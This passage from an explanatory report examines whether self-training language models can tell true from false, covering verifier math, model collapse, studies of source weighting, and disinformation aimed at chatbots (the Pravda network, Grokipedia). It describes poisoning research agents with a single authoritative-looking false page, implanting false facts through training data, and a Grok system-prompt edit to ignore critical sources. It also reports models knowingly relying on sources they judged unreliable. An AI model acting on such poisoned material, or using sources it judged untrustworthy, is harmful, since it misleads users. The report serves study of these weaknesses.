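| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
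| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Nothing in the loop tests whether the passage is true. The questions only cover the passage's content, so if it gave 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake, the reference answer would be 450°F too. SEAL would then select whichever notes taught the mistake best. It could therefore accidentally implant false facts, as Slocum and colleagues did on purpose.

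The model can also lose correct information without reading anything false. When Zweiger and colleagues had it learn passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. SEAL also needs questions with reference answers, which ordinary web pages don't have. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions while it has the passage to refer to. That would let SEAL learn from any web page, but it would still treat every page as correct.

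### Successors that learn from web pages

Some later systems do learn from ordinary documents. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays two roles. The Challenger reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the Reasoner has to answer it without seeing the document. Training on 20,000 documents, mostly from the web, raised the average score of one model, Qwen3-4B, from 35.8% to 44.9% on a range of math and reasoning tests.

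Liu and colleagues argue that models that train only on their own questions and answers amplify their own errors. They also argue that taking the answers from real documents ensures factual accuracy, but it ensures only that the answers match the documents.

Their formulas suggest when a false document would do harm. The Reasoner answers each question eight times, scoring 1 for an answer that matches the document and 0 otherwise. Training then pushes the model towards or away from each answer according to

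$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$. Suppose the document says 450°F and all eight answers say 350°F. Every score is 0, so is the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. If four of the eight answers say 450°F, each of those scores 1 against an average of 0.5, and training pushes the model towards 450°F. The Challenger's reward is also highest when half the answers match. So SPICE should resist falsehoods that the model firmly rejects and learn most readily from those that it half believes. This follows from the formulas and is not an experimental result.

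*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) adds a search engine. It trains one copy of a model to search English Wikipedia and write questions, and another to answer them by searching. At 3 billion parameters, the answering copy averaged 32.6% on seven sets of questions, nearly matching the 32.7% of a search model trained on human-written questions. A version with 7 billion parameters reached 37.2% after two rounds but fell to 36.0% after the third.

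The copy that writes questions gets the highest reward when exactly one of the other copy's five attempts matches its own answer. A difficult question will produce this result, but so will an ambiguous one, or a wrong answer from the question writer that the other copy happens to match once. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce wrong answers but don't eliminate them. The same problem remains in a successor, *Dr. Free* (2026), which reports that the question-writing model produces every question and answer the solving model learns from.

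*Golden Goose* (2026) describes a simpler way to turn web text into exercises. A language model hides a step of reasoning in a text and writes several plausible alternatives. The model in training has to pick the original step, which counts as correct whether or not it is true. The researchers made more than 700,000 of these exercises from math, programming and science texts, and others from raw FineWeb pages about cybersecurity.

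None of these systems learns from the live web, and all of them check whether a claim matches a document instead of whether it is true. That may be good enough for learning to search or reason, but it is less suitable for learning facts, especially from a deliberately misleading site.

EvoNote, an agent that writes corrections to misleading health posts, stores lessons from its earlier attempts and uses them in later ones. *Better with Experience* (2026), the paper that describes EvoNote, warns that an agent learning only from its own attempts may pass on the misconceptions it started with.

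### Why a program can check a proof but not a rumor

Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. In the same way, a program can check a formal proof line by line, or run a piece of code on test cases, without knowing who wrote it or what other people think of it. Tests are less conclusive than proofs because code can pass them all and still fail on an input nobody tried.

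Running a program can't show whether bixonimania causes dark patches on the eyelids. Someone has to look for patients, or for records by people who have examined them. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) points out that training with automatic checks doesn't carry over directly to knowledge-based subjects that have no automatic test. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) tries to get around this by adding a judge, a model that also learns during training. This allows training on open-ended questions, but something then has to establish that the judge is right.

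A self-training system is likely to improve unevenly. It could remove most of the bad arithmetic and broken code from what it learns while keeping the errors about medicine and history. Its rising math scores might lead people to trust its medical answers more than they should.

### Two checkers, and one checker used twice

For claims without an exact test, a system has to rely on checkers that make mistakes. Take 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true, and a checker that passes 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. It passes 760 true claims and 60 false ones, so the share that is true rises from 80% to

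$$\frac{760}{760+60} \approx 92.7\%$$

A different checker with the same error rates could then check the claims that the first one passed. If its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, it will again pass 95% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones.

| | True claims left | False claims left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| After one checker | 760 | 60 | 92.7% |
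| After the same checker again, with the same errors | 760 | 60 | 92.7% |
| After two independent checkers | 722 | 18 | 97.6% |
| After three independent checkers | 686 | 5 | 99.2% |

Each independent check that a claim passes multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Repeating the same check leaves the odds unchanged, because every claim that passed the first time passes again.

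Two independent checks also discard 78 true claims, and three discard 114. The checks will probably discard surprising true claims more often than others, because a checker that relies on what it has already learned will tend to reject claims that differ from it.

Real language models are somewhere between independent checkers and copies of one checker. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models acting as judges provided as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to do this less than once. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when they were unanimous. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only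 in the random numbers used in their training.

Shared errors make a second checker much less useful. Suppose it still passes 95% of the true claims, but shares so many errors with the first checker that it also passes 80% of the false claims the first one missed. That leaves 722 true claims and 48 false ones, or 93.8% true. The second check has removed 12 false claims and 38 true ones.

In self-training, the checker is often a copy of the model that is learning, or a closely related model, so the two are likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a model judging answers marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. The judge therefore overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company or family.

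### What happens without a checker

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about training on machine-written text. It describes model collapse, in which each generation of a model trains on text from the one before and its output gradually becomes less like the original human text.

Rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 is about a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is

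$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If that happens, the successor is trained on no text about the disease and can't pass the information on. Over many generations, more topics drop out this way, until the text barely resembles the original.

NELL's errors multiplied because it learned from its own false beliefs, but a model can collapse even if nobody adds a falsehood. Both problems can also occur together. In one experiment, researchers finetuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the output of the last. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with a muddled paragraph about church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

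The damage was much smaller when the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's training text. Developers can avoid the worst of model collapse by keeping their human-written text, and they have good reason to.

Checking the machine-written text also helps. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports an experiment in which models learned arithmetic from examples that another model had generated. Even with 10 million unchecked examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on, the new model did worse than the generator. It did better than the generator when the researchers used a good enough checker to select the examples.

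### Where a checked system ends up

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model repeatedly generates examples and retrains on those that a checker accepts. They proved their main results for linear regression, a simple statistical model that predicts one quantity from others.

The checker rejects examples that are too far from what it believes. The remaining ones are, on average, closer to the checker's belief than the model's own estimate was, so retraining moves the model in that direction. Leaving out random noise, a simplified version with a single quantity is

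$$\theta_{k+1} - \theta_c = \rho\,(\theta_k - \theta_c), \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

where $\theta_k$ is the model's estimate after $k$ rounds, $\theta_c$ is the value at the center of the checker's belief, and $\rho$ is the fraction of the gap that remains after each round. The true value does not appear in the equation at all.

Say the right temperature for a cake is 350°F, the model starts at 320°F, and each round halves the gap between the model and the checker:

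| Round | Checker believes 350°F | Checker believes 360°F | Checker believes 400°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| 1 | 335 | 340 | 360 |
| 2 | 342.5 | 350 | 380 |
| 3 | 346 | 355 | 390 |
| Eventually | 350 | 360 | 400 |

With the slightly mistaken checker, the model reaches the right answer after two rounds and then moves past it, but it still ends up closer to the truth than it started. With the badly mistaken checker, the first round cuts the error from 30 degrees to 10, but the model ends with an error of 50 degrees. Anyone who tested the model only after the first round would conclude that the method worked.

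In the theory, the model ends up with the checker's belief. A stricter checker changes only how quickly it gets there, and more rounds of training don't change the result. If the checker is an earlier version of the same model, as in xAI's plan to retrain Grok on text that Grok has corrected, errors that the earlier version can't recognize will remain in the new one.

Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a model on 500 images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, each time keeping the 10% that a checker rated most realistic. The model reached 21.2 on a measure of how much its images differ from real ones (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without a checker, the images got much worse, and with weak checkers, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

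The model had trained on 500 images of digits, while its best checker had trained on all 60,000. Most of what the model appeared to teach itself about drawing must therefore have come from that checker. The checker also rejected too many of the digits that were hard to generate, so even a good checker can cause some of the loss of rare material that it is supposed to prevent.

The evidence for language models is weaker. The researchers retrained a small one on its own news summaries, and it improved before leveling off. But their checker compared each summary with one written by a person, so the experiment didn't test a checker that has no correct answer to compare against. The proof also assumes that there is a single correct set of values to learn, which the researchers acknowledge may not be true for language.

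### Whether models can find their own factual errors

A model wouldn't need an external checker if it could find its own mistakes by thinking again, but the evidence so far is mostly discouraging. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models without outside feedback frequently failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems. It also warns that a model that corrects itself after a web search or a failed test hasn't shown that it can recognize its mistakes unaided.

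A model sometimes has the knowledge to correct an error but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models tested overlooked errors in their own output, though they could catch the same kind of error when it came from an outside source. On one set of math problems, they used words that signal a correction almost three times as often when the error came from outside. A developer may be able to get around this problem by showing a model its own answer as if someone else had written it.

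A common way to detect errors is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A model that had wrongly learned to bake cakes at 450°F, for example, could repeat that temperature each time and pass. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that such methods "detect consistency, not correctness". In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but as many consistent errors or more. All four types of detection method in that study had trouble detecting the consistent errors.

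Adding evidence from the internal activity of a second model improved detection considerably, because different models often make different consistent errors. But a second model is an outside checker, and it helps only with errors it doesn't share with the first model.

Systems do better when they can tell whether they have succeeded. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that carries out household tasks, such as taking an alarm clock to a lamp, and edits its own weights to remove bad habits. It tests each change on tasks it has set aside. In one case, small initial tests suggested an improvement that the reserved tasks didn't confirm, and the agent relied on the latter. After a successful edit, it completed 45.2% of new tasks, up from 41.6%.

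*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model could find where it was failing, edit the weights responsible, and keep only the edits that its tests supported. Within the one family of models tested, larger models were better at this. These results are early evidence that a capable system can repair a defect it has found, provided the defect makes it fail a test.

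However, a better score isn't always a good reason to keep a change. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many lessons that improved an agent's performance on a task were unsafe shortcuts or applied too broadly. Its method tries to refute each lesson before storing it permanently, but this catches only lessons that cause problems in at least one test.

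## How models weigh sources when they read the live web

When a chatbot with web search misjudges a page, usually no program flags the error, but it may affect only that answer. A self-improving system that learned from the live web would judge pages the same way to get new material, and if it later trained on what it had accepted, the error could last.

### Asking a model to change its mind

The largest test of how models weigh sources comes from Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. Each trial has three steps:

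1. The researchers ask a model for a number, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973.
2. They tell it that a named news site gives a certain number, and ask what it thinks now.
3. They measure how far its answer has moved.

The number from the news site was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites were real and evenly split across three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability. The reliability scores combined several existing ratings. Reliable sites were no more likely than unreliable ones to give the right number, which let the researchers separate the effect of the source from the effect of the claim. They ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, using 4,248 questions. Many came from old surveys and World Bank statistics that the models were unlikely to have memorized.

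Source discernment is the correlation between the size of a model's change and the reliability of the site. It can run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that reliability made no difference. Truth discernment is the correlation between the size of the change and how much the claim would improve the model's answer:

$$I = |P - T| - |C - T|$$

Here $P$ is the model's first answer, $T$ is the true answer and $C$ is the claim. If the true answer is 40 and the model first answers 30, a claim of 40 has an improvement of 10 and a claim of 80 has an improvement of −30. The model doesn't have access to $T$, but it may have enough information to treat 80 as implausible and move its answer less towards it.

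Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for all 13 models. Truth discernment ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. The table shows the results across all the trials.

| First answer | What the model did after the claim | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept it | 28.3% |
| Right | Gave it up | 8.2% |
| Wrong | Moved towards the truth | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% |
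| Wrong | Kept it | 20.1% |

When a model changed a wrong answer, the change was slightly more likely to make it worse. But four out of five of the possible multipliers produced a false claim, so readily accepting claims harmed a model's answers more here than it would on most of the web. Models differed most in how often they kept a right answer after reading a false claim. GPT-5 kept 92% of its right answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53%.

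A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, but both correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness, which would be the same shortcut PageRank uses.

These correlations are probably too low because each change was recorded in the question's own units. A question about a country's population can produce a change of millions, while a question about a percentage can't, whichever site the model reads. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing trials with the same question and the same claimed number. The more reliable site produced the larger change in 51% to 52% of these pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Someone relying on one of these models would therefore have got much the same answer whether the model had read a reliable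 site or an unreliable one.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgement

A model might fail to favor reliable sites because it can't identify them. Or it might identify a tabloid as less reliable than a news agency and still change its answer just as much for both. To tell these failures apart, the researchers prompted each model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its new answer, and to change its answer more for reliable sites.

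The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the existing reliability scores, so the ratings were partly accurate but wrong about many sites. The size of the models' changes had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so models often did not follow the ratings they had just written. The second correlation may overstate how much models relied on a site's reputation, because a model saw the claim before it rated the site. If it gave low ratings to sites whose claims it already treated as unlikely, its ratings and changes would correlate even if reputation had no effect.

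Having models rate the source first raised source discernment to 0.089, about three times its usual level. This takes almost no extra effort, so developers may as well do it, but the models still gave little weight to how reliable the source actually was. Asking a model whether its first answer had been correct made it better at keeping right answers. Asking it to follow Bayes' rule improved source discernment, but also made it change its answers too much and abandon more of the right ones.

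Newer and larger models were generally better at telling true claims from false ones. Truth discernment rose from 0.08 in GPT-4o to 0.22 in GPT-5 and improved in all four comparisons between an older model and its successor, though it fell with size in one family, Qwen2.5. Source discernment showed no such trend. It rose in a few comparisons, but GPT-5's score was about half of GPT-4o's. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model see whether a claim fits what it knows, whereas judging a website requires knowledge of that website.

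GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is among the newest of the 13 models, so none of them is close to the strongest models of late 2026. Current models may well be much better at telling true claims from false ones, but the trend gives less reason to expect that they have learned to weigh sources.

The models also made the best use of claims on subjects they already knew well. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, the accuracy of a model's first answers correlated at 0.58 with its ratio of good changes to bad ones. This is a problem for a system that reads the web to fill gaps in its knowledge, because it is worst at judging which claims to accept on the subjects it knows least about.

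### An encyclopedia against fan fiction

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) imitates sources whose quality hardly anyone would dispute. GPT-4o wrote the test documents in the style of Encyclopedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site and unattributed conspiracy writing. They describe invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could know the answers from training. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a piece of fan fiction remembers it as $9.5 billion.

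Each document came with a web address, among irrelevant pages, and the researchers told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. There were three tasks:

- **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, and the model should say that it doesn't know.
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A good source and a bad one give different answers, and the model should give the good source's answer.
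- **Filtering.** The model writes a summary from a good source and a bad one, and should leave out whatever only the bad one contains.

The table gives the failure rates when the bad source was the unattributed conspiracy writing and, in the second and third tasks, the good source was Britannica.

| Model | Ignoring a dubious source | Resolving a contradiction | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 33% | 40% |
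| GPT-4o | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 3% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 3% | 27% |
| o3 | 100% | 2% | 42% |

When OpenAI's o3 had both the Britannica document and the conspiracy writing, it almost always chose Britannica, so it could tell which was better. When it had only the conspiracy writing, it repeated what it read every time. Models that reason at length before answering were better at resolving contradictions, but size made little difference within a model family. The first task is strict because it doesn't let a model discount the source by giving the figure and adding that it comes from a short story. But the researchers had told the models to abstain unless they had reliable information.

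A model can judge that a source isn't factual and still use its claims. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and not a factual source. It then drafted a sentence suggesting that the agency might run grant programs that only the fan fiction mentioned. The final summary named one of these programs.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and planted a contradictory detail in each pair, such as the color of someone's shirt. Gemini failed to give Reuters' version 24% of the time, compared with 9% on the invented documents. It often answered that it didn't know. When the researchers asked it to explain one of these answers, it described the Reuters article as more trustworthy.

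Ashkinaze and colleagues found the same gap between rating a source and using the rating. The gap weakens the argument from self-correction, which assumes that a system able to recognize a bad source will treat it as one.

### Advice from a source that is always wrong

A model reading the web has to estimate how reliable a website is, and it can get this wrong. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, removed the need to estimate by telling models exactly how reliable the source was. They gave models multiple-choice exam questions with four options and said that an independent predictor had chosen one of them. The predictor was correct with a stated probability $r$ and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random.

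If the option it names is right, the predictor names it with probability $r$. If another option is right, it names this one with probability $(1-r)/3$. The likelihood ratio is therefore

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At 25% accuracy the ratio is 1, and the advice is worthless. Below 25%, the model should treat the advice as evidence against the option it recommends, and if the advice is always wrong, the model can rule that option out.

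The researchers gave each model the same questions and the same advice, and changed only the stated accuracy. Without advice, both models in the table picked the option about 49% of the time. The second column shows the correct probability for an option that starts at 50%. The starting probability varied from question to question, so this column is only a rough guide to the averages beside it.

| Stated accuracy | Correct probability | Qwen 3.5-2B picked the option | Gemma 4-E2B picked the option |
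|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 79% | 73% |
| 5% | 14% | 84% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% | 85% | 72% |
| 50% | 75% | 87% | 72% |
| 95% | 98% | 94% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 96% | 78% |

Both models moved strongly towards the advice of a predictor they had just learned was always wrong. Gemma's response hardly depended on the stated accuracy. Yet both models picked an option less often when the advice ruled it out directly, by saying that a professor thought the answer was *not* that option. They seem to have reacted to the suggestion itself and mostly ignored the description of who made it.

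A malicious actor trying to mislead the model still had a small positive influence on average, though much less than the user's dog. When a professor's or a dog's suggestion was placed inside a mock search result, a warning not to trust it reduced its influence but didn't remove it.

Guo and colleagues propose that models may learn to follow worthless sources because later training rewards them for going along with suggestions. They trained a tiny model from scratch, rewarding it equally for following an informative source and a worthless one, and it learned to follow both. This doesn't show that Qwen and Gemma acquired the habit in the same way.

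These models are very small (2 to 4 billion parameters) because the researchers needed hundreds of answers to every question. A much larger model might have no trouble with a predictor that is always wrong. The result matters more for the cheap models that developers use to filter or check large amounts of text.

### How far a one-line claim resembles browsing

One objection to these experiments is that they tell the model only that a certain site gives a certain number, whereas a real web page has an argument, a date and perhaps a link to its data. Low source discernment could also be reasonable caution about hearsay. A sensible reader might ignore an unsupported remark about what a newspaper said, because the person passing it on could be wrong about the newspaper.

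Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the last point on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. They told the models either that they had searched the web and verified what the site said, or that they had found the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04. With 2,000 trials for each wording, the researchers could have missed a small improvement, but not a large one. So the hearsay wording isn't the main problem, although a one-line search result is still very different from an article.

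Models respond very differently to a source when they see a whole page and have to judge its credibility. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed screenshots of news articles on ordinary subjects to vision-language models, which can read images. They changed only the name or logo at the top and asked whether this was a credible news source. Of the probability one model gave to "yes" or "no", 99.8% went to "yes" for the New York Times and 1% for the National Enquirer. Its ranking of eight outlets mostly matched professional ratings, although it trusted the Daily Mail more than the ratings justified. A respected name could also outweigh warning signs in the article.

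This result is compatible with the tests with numbers. Liao and Cao asked about the source itself, so a model only had to remember its reputation. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked about something else and checked whether the source's reputation affected the answer. Together, the results suggest that a model can know which outlets people trust but make little use of that knowledge unless asked. The screenshots covered only eight well-known outlets, so they didn't test the obscure sites that a model is likely to know least about.

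Models use a source's track record if they can see it. In an experiment in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models read a log of weekly river forecasts by two people in an imaginary village. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models rated a new forecast 16 to 41 points more likely to be true when it came from the better forecaster.

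Five of the six also trusted the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more on other natural matters, such as whether conditions in the goat pens caused a fever. The difference was at most 6 points for claims that spirits had caused the same events. Limiting trust in this way is sensible in principle, because a good record on rivers is weak evidence about anything else.

Guan's result suggests that a search tool could help by showing a model each site's record of accuracy, as estimated by a method like Knowledge-Based Trust, instead of leaving the model to recall the site's reputation. The model would then have the kind of evidence that Goldman thinks is best for outsiders. But Guo and colleagues' result suggests that a small model might read the record and ignore it.

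### Whether agents look for a second source

An agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of steps by itself, such as running searches, opening pages and writing a report. Unlike the models in the earlier tests, an agent can check a claim by looking it up. Google, OpenAI and others offer research agents as products, and a self-improving system would presumably work in a similar way.

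*DRNOISE* (2026) tests whether agents check a document against other evidence when nobody reminds them to. The researchers gave agents access to the records they needed to work out the right answer. They then added one plausible document that stated a false answer directly, and left the task, the records and the search tool unchanged. The agents did not consistently consult the records and reconcile them with the document, which the paper calls "verification inertia".

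Agents that adopted the false answer had also run shorter searches and covered fewer of the records. The short searches could be a result of the mistake rather than its cause, since an agent that thinks it has found the answer has no reason to keep searching. The researchers also ran tests in which they intervened in the agents' work, and these too pointed to insufficient checking.

Extra searches did little for the fact-checking program FIRE, but in *DRNOISE* the correct records were always there to find.

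In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that how often research agents endorsed a false conclusion varied substantially with the agent's design and the stage at which it encountered a misleading document. They generated 5,933 such documents and introduced them at different points in the work of three agents, DeerFlow, WebThinker and Google's Gemini Deep Research. They counted only reports that endorsed the false conclusion, not those that only mentioned it.

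It also varied with the source's apparent authority and the document's style. Neither the document's position in the search results nor further documents after the first mattered much. Someone trying to mislead such an agent would therefore do better to write one official-looking page than to publish many copies, at least if the agent is sure to find the page.

When Zhu and colleagues had models verify the documents, the models consistently classified them as misleading, but agents could still adopt their conclusions during a long investigation. Defenses applied before and after the investigation reduced this but did not eliminate it, so the researchers recommend checking evidence each time it enters the agent's notes or the final report.

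Some developers build source checks into their systems. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research agent that scores the quality of its sources and records where they disagree. Its developers say it still can't fully prevent early search results from biasing a report, or citations from failing to match what the sources state. They want people to check its drafts before anyone uses them in medicine, law or finance.

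Finding a second source doesn't help the user if the model's answer leaves out the disagreement between sources. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models retrieved pages that contradicted each other on 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They split each answer into separate claims and compared every claim with every page. A hedged claim that fairly covered both sides counted as supported by both, but for slightly more than half of the claims, at least one page supported the claim and another contradicted it.

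Instructions to give a balanced answer barely changed this share. It fell from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and the strongest version of the instruction raised it from 54% to 56% for Qwen3-32B. The questions were deliberately contentious, so the share would be lower in ordinary use. But the researchers cite earlier work in which a quarter of open-ended factual questions, even unambiguous ones, led to contradictory pages.

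### The Pravda network

The operators of the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages, may already be trying to exploit these weaknesses. Hardly anyone reads the sites, but the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that they were publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. It suggested that the articles might be meant for AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

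NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request for help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false claims about a third of the time, and seven of the ten linked to Pravda articles. NewsGuard concluded that the network was succeeding in getting its claims into chatbots' answers.

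Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues came to a different conclusion in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in August 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a note that the claim was unverified or disputed. They think chatbots cite these sites mainly because of data voids, which are subjects that reliable outlets have barely covered, so searches return whatever else is available.

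The two rates aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have promoted, and two of its three prompt styles pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. Alyukov and colleagues used fewer questions and describe their study as small. When a chatbot repeated a claim without a link, neither group could tell whether the claim came from training or from a search.

The explanations make different predictions. If volume alone is the cause, chatbots should repeat the network's claims even on subjects that reliable outlets cover well. If data voids are the cause, chatbots should repeat them mostly on obscure subjects, and stop once a good article appears. Alyukov and colleagues' results fit the second prediction better, and so does the finding that extra documents after the first have little effect on research agents.

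But both explanations can be true. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, whether or not it aims to. Grokipedia, which chatbots also cite, could fill some too.

The SMeL Test's first task resembles a data void, because the model sees only one source and has no reason to believe its answer. o3 failed this task nearly every time, although it was very good at choosing between two sources. Publishing a single reliable article on an obscure subject might therefore protect chatbots better than removing most copies of a false one. Bixonimania, an invented disease, began in the same kind of void, because the first pages about it were the fabricated ones.

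## Grok and Grokipedia, an attempt to correct the record by machine

In June 2025, Elon Musk announced a plan to rewrite all human knowledge with Grok, the language model made by his company xAI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, a new version of Grok would use "advanced reasoning" to add missing information and delete errors. xAI would then retrain Grok on the result.

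### The plan and the objections to it

Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected text contain "far too much garbage", and that Grok was "parroting legacy media". His plan to have Grok correct such text puts the argument from self-correction into practice, and it has the same weakness, because Grok had learned from that text.

Musk also asked users of X, his social network, to reply with "divisive facts" for the new round of training, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true. xAI would have had to check these statements too, because a reply on X is only one person's word and the people who answer Musk's posts are not a random sample.

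Critics worried more about who would decide what counted as an error. The Decoder pointed out that in February 2025 an xAI employee had changed Grok's standing instructions so that it ignored sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI called the change unauthorized and reversed it. The Decoder expected the retraining to push Grok further towards Musk's politics. A retrained model tends to take on its checker's errors, so any slant in the Grok that did the correcting could carry over to the next one.

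### What Grok did with Wikipedia's articles

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, is the closest thing so far to the first half of Musk's plan. It opened on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles. The next day, Musk posted that it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy", as Tuquero (2025) reports in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*.

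Bill Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, quotes Musk as saying that programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". The resulting articles are labeled as fact-checked by Grok.

In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise but did this study independently.) They downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles within three days of the launch and matched them to English Wikipedia articles with identical titles. They then split the articles into overlapping pieces of 250 tokens and used a small model to turn each piece into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, which is 1 when the pieces have the same meaning.

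About 56% of the Grokipedia articles had a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the rest. Some articles without the notice were copies too. The one on the Mejia power station in India repeats Wikipedia's opening word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996", which any check that involved reading the sentence should have caught.

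Grok rewrote Wikipedia's best articles much more often than its short or unfinished ones. It also concentrated on disputed subjects, where 93% of the articles had no notice, compared with 44% overall. This pattern makes more sense if the main aim was to change how Wikipedia presents those subjects than if it was to find errors, because articles that many editors have argued over presumably contain fewer errors.

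Saeed and Razniewski (2026) note in *LLMpedia* that xAI has disclosed no methodology, so outsiders don't know what instructions Grok had for choosing sources or what it did to an article before labeling it as fact-checked.

### Which sources Grok used

Triedman and Mantzarlis rated Grokipedia's sources using two existing measures. Wikipedia's editors have classified 880 frequently discussed sites, for instance as generally reliable, generally unreliable or blacklisted. Other researchers had combined several expert ratings of news sites into scores from 0 to 1.

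| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to sites with an expert score of at least 0.6 | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, only articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Wikipedia was bound to do well on its own editors' list, but it also does better on the expert scores. Neither rating covers most of the citations on either site.

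Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Stormfront accounted for only about one in a million of Grokipedia's roughly 40 million citations, and an article about the forum might have good reason to cite it. The way Grok used such sites is more worrying. Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about deaths among associates of Bill and Hillary Clinton, describes InfoWars' coverage without warning readers that the site is unreliable.

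None of this shows whether Grok misjudged the sites or was instructed to use a wider range of sources. Other models have rated a source as poor and relied on it anyway, so Grok could have cited these sites even if it judged them correctly.

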